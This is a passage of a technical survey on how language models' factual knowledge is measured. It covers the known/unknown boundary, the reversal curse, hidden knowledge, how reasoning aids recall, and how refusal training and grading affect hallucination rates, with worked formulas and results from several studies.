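| Ada Verrin started a magazine. What was its name? | 60% | 7 of 10 | MaybeKnown | 0.40, Known |
| Who founded the magazine *Saltmarsh*? | 30% | 0 of 10 | WeaklyKnown | 0.60, Unknown |
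| Whose magazine was *Saltmarsh*? | 0% | 0 of 10 | Unknown | 0.10, Known |

The numbers were chosen to make the tests disagree, but they are possible. SliCK grades one wording at a time, so this fact can receive any of the four grades, depending on how the question is worded. The hallucination score matches SliCK on the direct questions but gives the opposite result on both reverse ones. On "Who founded the magazine *Saltmarsh*?", some of the model's answers are right, but they vary too much for the score to count the fact as known. On "Whose magazine was *Saltmarsh*?", the model names the same wrong editor nine times out of ten, and the score counts the fact as known because the answers are consistent.

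Calderon and colleagues would call the fact encoded, because the model can complete the article, but not known, because it fails the reverse questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the fact is also inside the survey's parametric boundary but outside its outward boundary. Someone who tried only the two direct questions would have placed it inside both boundaries.

Which label is useful depends on its purpose. Someone choosing facts to teach the model would want to know that the fact about *Saltmarsh* is already stored, while a librarian who needs the founders of old magazines would be right to treat it as unknown. The choice of label also affects what training appears to achieve. If fine-tuning only made the model better at reverse questions, this fact could become known under the test of Calderon and colleagues even though the model had learned nothing about Ada Verrin and the parametric boundary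 had not moved.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Labeling each fact as either known or unknown can misstate how much a model has learned. With a threshold of 50%, the label stays "unknown" if training raises the success rate on a question from 5% to 45%, but changes to "known" if the rate rises from 49% to 51%. In SliCK, 40% of the facts were in the two middle grades, where the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

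A different way to measure degrees is to look at how the model ranks possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each correct answer $a$ with each plausible wrong one $\tilde{a}$ and count the pairs in which the correct one scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs, $S$ is the scoring method, such as the probability the model gives an answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all phrasings of the question gives the model's degree of knowledge of the fact. A value of 1 means perfect knowledge, and random scores would give about 0.5. In practice the team used only one phrasing per fact, because each question already required sampling 1,000 answers.

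Ranking avoids a problem with judging a model by the single answer it writes, which may not be its most probable one. Suppose that, asked about Ada Verrin's magazine, a model gives "Tide" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "Salt" 0.35. After "Tide", the probability splits equally between *Tidewater* and *Tidemark*, leaving each with 0.20. After "Salt", the model almost always continues to *Saltmarsh*, which gets about 0.34. Greedy decoding picks "Tide" and produces a false answer, while ranking puts *Saltmarsh* first because it is the most probable complete answer.

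A model's degree of knowledge also depends on the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) starts from Bayesian epistemology, which measures degrees of belief as probabilities. Irrelevant evidence should not change these probabilities, but adding it to the prompt made language models less confident and less accurate. A degree of belief therefore also needs to be reported with the prompt used to measure it.

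The boundary itself can be made gradual. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, measure the entropy $E$ of a model's response, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. They then give each question a probability of being inside the boundary:

$$P(\text{inside} \mid E) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(E_{\text{th}} - E)}}$$

This value is exactly 0.5 at the threshold $E_{\text{th}}$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply it changes on either side. The gradual change represents borderline facts more fairly than a sharp line would. But Wang and Lu describe the inside as the questions that a model can answer both confidently and accurately, and entropy measures only confidence. A question that the model answers confidently but wrongly, such as who edited *Saltmarsh*, could well be counted as inside.

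### When two regions are enough

Dividing facts into known and unknown is a fair simplification when a study can leave out the facts in between. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examines how learning new facts affects old ones. It grades facts with SliCK and keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones, discarding the two middle grades. A HighlyKnown fact becomes Unknown only if the model goes from ten right greedy answers to none and also loses every right sampled answer, so chance variation in the test will rarely move a fact from one group to the other. However, the main results don't directly cover facts that a model half knows, which may be the easiest to lose or to strengthen.

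Invented facts can also be separated cleanly into known and unknown. If researchers make up a person and a birthplace, no model can have stored the connection before being trained on it, so any earlier correct answer can only be a guess. Researchers can estimate how often guesses are right by asking about other invented people whom they leave out of the training. They can't be as certain about most real facts, because outsiders seldom know what was in a commercial model's training text.

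For an ordinary mixture of facts, two labels can still be enough to compare a model before and after training if the questions, prompts, temperature and threshold stay the same. The comparison is unreliable if training changes how the model handles the test. For example, a base model that has learned to give short answers may pass many more questions about facts it had already stored.

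## Never stored, or stored and out of reach

A fact on the unknown side of the boundary may be missing from the model's parameters, or the model may have stored it but fail to recall it when asked. Training has to add a missing fact, but it only has to make a stored one easier to recall, which might not require showing the model the fact again. Two large studies from 2026 disagree about which kind is more common. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly every fact in the test. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues concluded that most of the facts that five open models got wrong were missing.

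### Stored facts that don't come out

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. They chose facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time, and used web search to discard any whose questions had more than one possible answer. Each fact has two passage tasks that test encoding, four questions that test recall, and four multiple-choice questions. They tested thirteen models both with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes for itself before it answers.

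GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. More than 70% of the errors by the later GPT-5.2 involved facts it had encoded.

Smaller models lack many more facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall did not keep pace with storage as the models grew. The share of facts that a Gemma model had stored but could not recall without reasoning peaked at 40%.

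Some of the facts counted as encoded may be good guesses, because a passage of about 100 words narrows down what could come next. The filter for guessable facts reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Calderon and colleagues have evidence that the "encoded" label reflects storage. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts encoded but not known, and only 5–20% of those not encoded. However, the same pattern could appear if the passage test partly separated easy facts from hard ones. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how much guessing contributes, since the model can't have stored those facts.

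### The reversal curse

A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* to illustrate the reversal curse, a model's failure to answer a question that runs in the opposite direction to its training text. The term applies only where the reversed statement follows from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Paris is a city", for example, doesn't imply that any given city is Paris.

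The likely cause is next-token prediction. Training on the sentence about Alice makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but it doesn't train the model to produce "Alice" after a mention of Bob. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with new, mostly invented facts. The models saw the test facts in only one direction, but they saw many other facts in both, so they could have learned that the relations were reversible. After ordinary training, they answered close to 0% of the reverse questions about the test facts. The team then hid some of the words during training and made the models fill them in. This raised a Gemma model's success rate to 45% on facts about invented celebrities. The rate fell back to 0% when the team never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for.

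Even the models that had learned to answer reverse questions seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from other pairs of facts. Ma and colleagues raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 50% in a 1-billion-parameter model by changing only the fine-tuning data.

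Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. But on multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. They infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to produce the answer.

Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because it puts the missing name in front of the model. One tested fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model asked which band played its first gig there, with Oasis among the options, can answer using only the forward link, from Oasis to the club. The gap of only nine points for GPT-5 is also compatible with separate storage, since many Wikipedia facts probably appear in both orders in the training text. So whether a reverse failure counts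 as lost access or a missing fact depends partly on whether the two directions count as one fact or two.

### Five models and 791,060 obscure facts

Aijaz and colleagues built their test from 791,060 facts about Arab culture in the Arabic Wikipedia, with one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. They tested five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-oss-120B, and sampled eight answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% but fewer than 75% were right, and unknown otherwise.

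Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the tenth of facts from the most-read pages, at least 58% were unknown for each model. These figures are somewhat too high, because the automatic grader disagreed with a more careful one on 5–13% of answers, mostly because it rejected correct ones. When Gemma-4-12B answered questions on about 5,000 of the facts again, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones kept their label, compared with only 59.6% of the weak ones.

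Different models failed on many of the same facts. The team measured the overlap between two sets of facts by dividing the number in both by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1. Between models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and only 0.16–0.61 for known facts.

The paper takes its title from this contrast, but much of the contrast arises because the unknown sets are larger than the known sets. If two models each knew a random 15% of the facts, their unknown sets would overlap by 0.74 and their known sets by 0.08. Aijaz and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance for each pair of models. The unknown sets overlapped 1.1–1.6 times as much as expected, and the known sets 5–12 times as much. Relative to chance, then, the models agreed more on what they knew than on what they didn't. The raw overlap is still useful for avoiding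 testing a new model from scratch. A fact on one model's unknown list was also unknown to another model 76–99% of the time, which is 4–22 percentage points better than assuming that everything is unknown.

A larger model helped only a little. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters in the Gemma 4 family raised the known share from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. Reasoning helped even less, raising the known share of Gemma-4-12B to 9.0% in Arabic and 11.7% in English. The highest reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120B used about 20 times as many reasoning tokens as the lowest and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%, but in English it did slightly worse than the middle setting.

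The team also tried to predict the label before the model had written anything. They gave a simple classifier the model's hidden state (a list of numbers inside the network) at the end of the question. Given one known fact and one that the model had got wrong all eight times, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–95% of the time. Ranking them by question length or page popularity was correct at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

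### Why the two studies disagree

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150, from fairly prominent Wikipedia pages | 791,060, about Arab culture |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro | 5 open models, 8–120 billion parameters |
| Test of storage | Original passage | None with the passage |
| Test of recall | Four questions, each more than half right | One question per language, at least 75% right |
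| Main result | Strongest models encode 95–98% | 67–93% unknown |
| With reasoning | Strongest models' failures fall from 26–34% to 11–12% | Gemma-4-12B's known share in Arabic rises from 6.5% to 9.0% |

The measurements are compatible. Aijaz and colleagues report no test in which a model completes the original passage, so their unknown group can include facts that a model has stored but can't recall. There can be many such facts. Gemma 3 27B had not encoded 23% of Calderon and colleagues' facts, but a test using only questions could have labelled up to 63% of them unknown.

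Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that their unknown facts are missing from the model. First, for 91–98% of these facts, none of the eight samples contained the right answer. But a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time would miss it in all eight samples about two times in three. Second, a classifier can distinguish unknown facts from known ones using the model's hidden state. But the classifier learned only to separate facts that the model answers correctly from facts that it doesn't, and a stored fact that the model can't reach might look much like a missing one.

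The small gain from reasoning is better evidence that most of these facts were never stored. Reasoning moved a net 3% or so of the Arabic facts that Gemma-4-12B had not known into the known group. If it recovered 40% of stored facts, the bottom of the range Calderon and colleagues found, then at most about 7% of those unknown facts were stored. The recovery rate is probably lower for a smaller model and more obscure facts, and the two studies used different criteria for knowing a fact. But the rate would have to be about 5% or less for half of the unknown facts to have been stored.

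Obscurity is another plausible reason for the difference. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent, while many of the Arabic ones may appear on only one page. The quality of the questions may also contribute. In a check of 1,500 of the Arabic facts, the source sentence never contradicted the expected answer, but in 12% of cases it did not fully determine it. Calderon and colleagues used strict filters, which removed more than half of their candidate facts.

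Lost access also occurs in models other than the strongest commercial ones. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the hint also makes guessing easier, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer.

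To check for this, the team compared the correct start of an answer with a wrong start that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally probable. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This indicates that the models had stored some information, but it also suggests that some of the corrections came from guessing. The improvement was among the smallest in Arabic. Missing facts could explain this, but the first token of an Arabic answer is also usually a single letter, which gives less of a hint.

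Most errors that the strongest models make about well-documented facts are probably failures to retrieve something they stored, but the open models probably never stored most of the Arabic facts. Researchers could check this second conclusion with the passage test, because Aijaz and colleagues took every fact from a known article.

### Hidden knowledge

A model may hold information about a right answer that never appears in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues say a model has such hidden knowledge if a method that reads its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any method that uses only its output probabilities. They trained a classifier on the internal states of three open models with 7–9 billion parameters and tested it on about 1,700 questions. By their measure, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based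 method, from 14% more in Llama to 57% more in Gemma.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the right answer was added to the list by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. So for roughly one in six of the questions the model failed 1,000 times, the classifier could still pick out the right answer from the model's internal states. Repeated failure therefore doesn't prove that a fact is missing, even with far more than eight samples.

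Internal states are a less reliable guide to any particular fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its main title with Sok and colleagues' study, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined failures by eight small open models. They checked whether the first token of the right answer stood out in the middle layers against up to eight wrong answers of the same kind. Three ways of decoding the layers found it in 23–43% of failures, compared with 10–15% for a control trained on random labels. But all three found it in only 10–16% of failures, so whether a fact looks hidden or absent often depends on the decoder.

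Ruscio and Thompson also adjusted the network's final state to favour the right answer. The models then produced the right first token in 83–92% of all failures, but the whole right answer in only 30–38%. Failures where the right token had been visible in the middle layers were no easier to repair than the rest, so a trace of the answer inside the model evidently doesn't mean that the model can readily produce it.

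### How reasoning brings facts to the surface

Reasoning helps with mathematics by breaking a problem into steps. It also helps models recall names and years, although recall doesn't seem to have any steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each setting. They counted the questions with at least one right answer among the first $k$ samples, a measure called pass@$k$.

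Reasoning raised pass@$k$ throughout, often more at high $k$. On SimpleQA questions, Qwen3-32B's score sometimes nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore reached answers that direct sampling seldom or never found in 100 attempts, rather than only making likely answers more likely. Multi-step questions did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

A higher pass@$k$ could also result from more varied guessing. Calderon and colleagues checked for this in their own data and found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning made the answers to a question more consistently right, which varied guessing would not do.

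Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Each token a model writes gives the network another pass before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less. On SimpleQA, the benefit began to shrink when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

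The rest comes mainly from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then removed every statement that gave the answer away and supplied the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. The model still answered correctly. Across all the questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than filler of similar length.

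The model can also recall false facts while reasoning. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

### Training a model to recall

A model has to reason afresh every time it answers, which is slow and expensive. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to improve direct recall instead. Three open models answered factual questions without reasoning, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The test used held-out facts, so the training could not have taught the models those answers. Accuracy changed as follows:

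| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% to 69.9% | 30.2% to 46.4% | 5.4% to 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9% to 65.9% | 22.8% to 36.9% | 3.6% to 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% to 59.9% | 21.4% to 34.1% | 4.2% to 3.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the training questions did much less. On Natural Questions, it changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.6 percentage points.

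Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question so they could see which failures the training repaired. On Natural Questions, it repaired about 52% of the failures where 9–16 of the 128 answers had been right, and 6–13% of those where none had been right. The team interprets the repairs in the second group as deeply suppressed facts. Some could equally be better guesses, since the reward favours a plausible guess over a poor one whether or not the model has stored the fact.

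Training only on questions that the model had got wrong in all 128 samples still produced 83% of the full improvement. During training, the model occasionally answered some of these questions correctly, and the reward made those correct answers more common.

A model can also score better by learning the kind of answer the grader expects. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b with a similar reward but let it reason first. On TriviaQA, the share of its answers that exactly matched the expected text rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Under a more lenient measure, which counted any answer containing the expected one, the share rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so much of the larger gain came from the form of the answers. Yang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a language model to judge meaning instead of exact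 wording. Their improvements also carried over between sets of questions, so the models had learned more than the conventions of one test.

### The boundary or the model's reach

Both reasoning and reinforcement learning can move the outward boundary, which depends on the questions a model answers correctly. Reasoning can't move the parametric boundary, which depends on what the parameters hold, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. It can only help the model recall more of the facts already stored or infer an answer from them.

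Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly helps models retrieve facts they already store, although it changes the parameters and could in principle add new ones. The trained models were far ahead when allowed only one or two answers per question. With 256 answers, the models without this training nearly caught up, because they could already produce most of the right answers, but only very rarely.

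Improving recall seems to help only up to a point. Neither reinforcement learning study found a clear improvement on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 4–5% of questions correctly before training. Models of that size may not have stored most of the facts, or right answers may have come up too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. The passage test could help distinguish these explanations and show what a successful training run had changed. If a model could complete the passage before training but answer the question only afterwards, its recall improved. If it could do neither before training but both afterwards, it probably learned the fact during training.

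## What a false answer shows about ignorance

The passage test requires the text that a fact came from, which testers often don't have. False answers are much easier to collect, but counting them is an imperfect way to measure a model's ignorance. A model may answer incorrectly about a fact it has learned, and may decline to answer or guess correctly when it lacks the fact.

### What makes up the rate of false answers

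Suppose someone asks a model a large number of factual questions. The model knows a share $k$ of the facts, under whatever test of knowledge the person has chosen. It answers a share $a$ of the questions about facts it doesn't know and declines the rest. By luck, a share $g$ of those answers are right. The model also gives false answers to a share $e$ of the questions about facts it does know. The share of all questions that get a false answer is then

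$$H = (1-k)\,a\,(1-g) + k\,e$$

Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts it is asked about and gets 5% of those wrong. It answers 90% of the questions about facts it doesn't know, and 10% of those guesses are right. Its developer then trains it to be more cautious, so that it answers only 30% of the questions about unknown facts, while the other rates stay the same.

| Outcome | Before ($a = 0.9$) | After ($a = 0.3$) |
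|---|---|---|
| Right | 60.6% | 58.2% |
| False, fact unknown | 32.4% | 10.8% |
| False, fact known | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Refused | 4.0% | 28.0% |

The rate of false answers falls by 61%, from 35.4% to 13.8%, although the model has learned nothing. It gives slightly fewer right answers, because it makes fewer lucky guesses. If $a$ had stayed at 0.9, the model would have needed to know 88% of the facts instead of 60% to get the same fall. Someone who knew only the 13.8% rate couldn't tell whether the model lacked 40% of the facts or 12%.

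The same quantities give the odds that a model lacks a particular fact, once it has given a false answer about it:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{known}\mid\text{false})} = \frac{1-k}{k}\times\frac{a(1-g)}{e}$$

On the right, $(1-k)/k$ is the odds that the model lacks the fact, before anyone has seen its answer. The other fraction is how many times more often the model answers falsely when it doesn't know a fact than when it does. For the original model these are 0.67 and 16.2, so the odds after a false answer are 10.8 to 1, and the probability that it lacks the fact is about 92%. For the cautious model the probability is 78%. Caution weakens the evidence because it removes only the false answers that come from ignorance. If the cautious model knew 95% of the facts, the probability would be 22%, so most of its false answers would be about facts it knew.

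These results depend on what counts as known. If $k$ covers every fact the model has stored, then $e$ includes every failure to recall a stored fact. Such failures probably account for most of the strongest models' errors about well-documented facts.

The lucky-guess rate $g$ depends mainly on the kind of question. It is about 1 in 365 for a birthday and 1 in 2 for a yes-or-no question. If all the questions in the example were yes-or-no questions, the original model would answer 21% of them falsely instead of 35.4%, and it would look better informed than it is.

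### Facts missing from the training text

No model can know every fact that people might ask about, because some are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on false answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Facts that appear once matter because we can use them to estimate how many never appear. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate behind this idea in 1953. If a fifth of the observations in a sample occurred only once, the next observation has about one chance in five of being something new.

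Their wider argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Make a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and half are false statements drawn at random. Then use the model's own probabilities to sort them, accepting an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items sorted wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") and $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes, then

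$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements with probabilities above the threshold and how often those statements occur in training text. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

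The bound follows from the two kinds of sorting error. Half of the test items are valid and half are false, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of false items accepted plus the share of valid items rejected. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if the test accepts a tenth of all the falsehoods, the model must write one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the test rejects a tenth of the valid items, a well-calibrated model writes statements with probabilities of at most $1/|E|$ about a tenth of the time. Few of those can be valid, because valid statements with such low probabilities together make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of what the model writes.

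If a person never appears in the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right birthday from the 364 wrong ones. Sorting then fails about half the time, $|V|/|E|$ is less than 1%, and the bound is close to 1. Almost every statement a well-calibrated base model makes about that birthday will therefore be false.

The bound still allows developers to reduce false answers by later training. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Such replies are rare in training text, so its $\delta$ would be close to 1, and the inequality would no longer require any false statements. In the first formula's terms, the bound describes a model with many unknown facts and a high $a$, and later training can lower $a$ without teaching the model any of those facts.

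### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the pressure towards a high $a$ to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a false answer or a refusal, so a guess has a better expected score than a refusal, however unlikely it is to be right. In the worked example, the original model scores 60.6 under this grading and the cautious one 58.2, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the original, which gives far more false answers. If a false answer lost a point instead, the original would score 25.2 and the cautious model 44.4, and a guess would beat a refusal only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

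Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because they think adding separate hallucination tests won't help much while most of the influential tests still penalise refusals. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's guessing comes from grading and how much from other parts of training, such as example conversations in which every question gets a full answer.

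Grading can also hide partial knowledge. If a model has learned only that someone was born in autumn, answering "sometime in autumn" gets no credit when the question asks for a date, but a guess such as "30 September" might. The guess is usually wrong and looks like complete ignorance, even though the model's information narrows the date to a quarter of the year.

Whether a model answers or declines also depends on whether it recognises the subject of the question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can link to a concept. Some features promote declining to answer and are active by default. Other features respond to familiar people and things, and suppress the first group. The model answers "basketball"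 when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. This was probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. So $a$ is higher for missing details about well-known subjects than for subjects the model has never come across. A map of a model's ignorance based on its false answers would therefore show too many gaps about well-known subjects and too few about unfamiliar ones, where the model mostly declines to answer.

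### Training a model to decline

A model's refusals can change a lot without much change in its knowledge. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stick to What You Know* when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,468 conversations. The standard version learned to imitate the original responses. For another version, Recall Rewrite, they first removed the claims that the base model didn't seem to know.

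To decide which claims to remove, they had a stronger model split each response into claims and write five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. The stronger model rewrote the responses without the claims that failed, and replaced a response with a refusal if too little remained.

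They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages, and checked the claims against those pages:

| | Standard | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The last two rows imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But supported claims also fell by half, so the drop in unsupported claims is not evidence that the model had learned more about these people. Becker and colleagues attribute the result to a more conservative policy about when to respond.

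The refusals were well targeted, since almost all concerned people about whom the standard model had hallucinated. But a mostly false biography usually contains some true claims, and a refusal omits those too. In a second test, on 500 subjects that people had asked chatbots about, the model also declined to discuss some well-known subjects. The formula for $H$ leaves out this loss of correct information, because it rests on the assumption that a model never refuses when it knows the fact.

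Counting refusals as correct can make the improvement look bigger. FActScore, one of the measures, averages the share of supported claims over all 500 biographies and treats a refusal as fully supported. It rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but only from about 34% to 52% with refusals excluded. Part of that smaller rise may come from the choice of people, since the biographies that the cautious model agreed to write were probably the easier ones.

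A model can also become more cautious without refusing, by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. Becker and colleagues tested an existing method that removes claims from the training responses if the base model gives them a low probability. A model trained this way refused only three biography requests and made 5,043 supported claims, almost as many as the standard model. It made roughly 6,100 unsupported claims, about a third fewer than the standard model. So $a$ applies to each claim separately in long answers, and counting refusals would miss most of the change.

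### Getting known facts wrong

Models also make false statements about facts they know. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HACK*, using trivia questions and three open models of 7–9 billion parameters. They asked each question directly, with both greedy decoding and sampling, and counted a fact as known if the model consistently answered correctly and as unknown if it consistently failed. They then asked about the known facts with other prompts that had the same meaning and collected the false answers.

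To check that the two groups differed in knowledge, they used steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Steering should help a model use a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one. It reduced false answers about known facts by up to 22%, and those about unknown facts by less than 8%. This supports the division into known and unknown, though not a sharp one. The smaller effect on unknown facts means that either the models had stored some of them or steering also improved the models' guesses.

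The experiment shows that $e$ is above zero but doesn't measure its size in ordinary use, because the team designed the prompts to bring out errors of this kind. They also counted any answer that differed from the expected text as a hallucination, so they may have included some correct answers that were worded differently.

Both base and instruction-tuned models gave some false answers about known facts with high certainty. These answers were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. Existing methods for reducing hallucinations did especially badly on them, even when they worked well on average. A detector that the team trained on such cases, using the models' internal states, did 1–5% better than the general-purpose methods. These errors are a problem for any test that uses uncertainty to detect ignorance, because the model is neither uncertain nor ignorant when it makes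 them.

### Consistent answers and true ones

Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko's hallucination score measures only uncertainty, so a question that a model always answers with the same falsehood counts as known. As a baseline, they also tested a dummy model that contains no facts and returns one fixed text for each question. Because its answers never vary, it had 0% of its questions in the Unknown for all four question sources, and so counts as more knowledgeable than any of the real models.

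A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get nearly the same result. All eleven replies to a question would be identical, the entailment model would find almost no contradiction between them, and the question would count as known. This is a problem for one extension that Ferdinan and colleagues propose, training a model to say "I don't know" instead of hallucinating. They hope that a model aware of its limits would ask itself more useful questions. If the training worked, the model would consistently decline the questions it couldn't answer, the score would class them as Known, and the self-learning loop would skip the facts it was supposed to find. The program would need to detect refusals and count them separately.

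The score can be compared with the two properties that Simhi and colleagues use to sort false answers, knowledge and certainty. The table below treats certainty as giving the same answer every time, which is close to what the score measures:

| | Answers vary | Same false answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Labelled Unknown, wrongly | Labelled Known, rightly |
| Model lacks the fact | Labelled Unknown, rightly | Labelled Known, wrongly |

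The score depends only on the column, so it doesn't measure ignorance, which depends only on the row. A model that knows a fact can also be labeled "Unknown" when its main answer is true. This probably happened with many of the 283 questions in the Unknown that Ferdinan and colleagues classed as cases where the model was merely unsure.

The method assumes that the model learned from correct text, so its consistent answers tend to be true. If the training text repeated an error, whether accidental or planted, the model may repeat it consistently too. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests adding a program that checks answers against reference texts. Even without such a check, the assumption is reasonable for many facts, since there are usually many ways to guess wrong and a model that guesses at random will seldom guess the same way ten times. It works less well when one wrong answer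 is much more plausible than the others, such as a country's largest city when the question asks for its capital.

### Accuracy and hallucination rates in current models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports right and false answers separately. Its test of factual knowledge, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced, penalises false answers but not refusals. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones. The firm also publishes an accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

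$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{false answers}}{\text{false answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a right one, not the share of its answers that are false. In the worked example, it drops from 90% to 33%, almost exactly matching the two values of $a$, and accuracy is close to $k$. The two published figures, accuracy and this rate, therefore give rough estimates of knowledge and willingness to guess, respectively, as long as lucky guesses and errors about known facts are rare.

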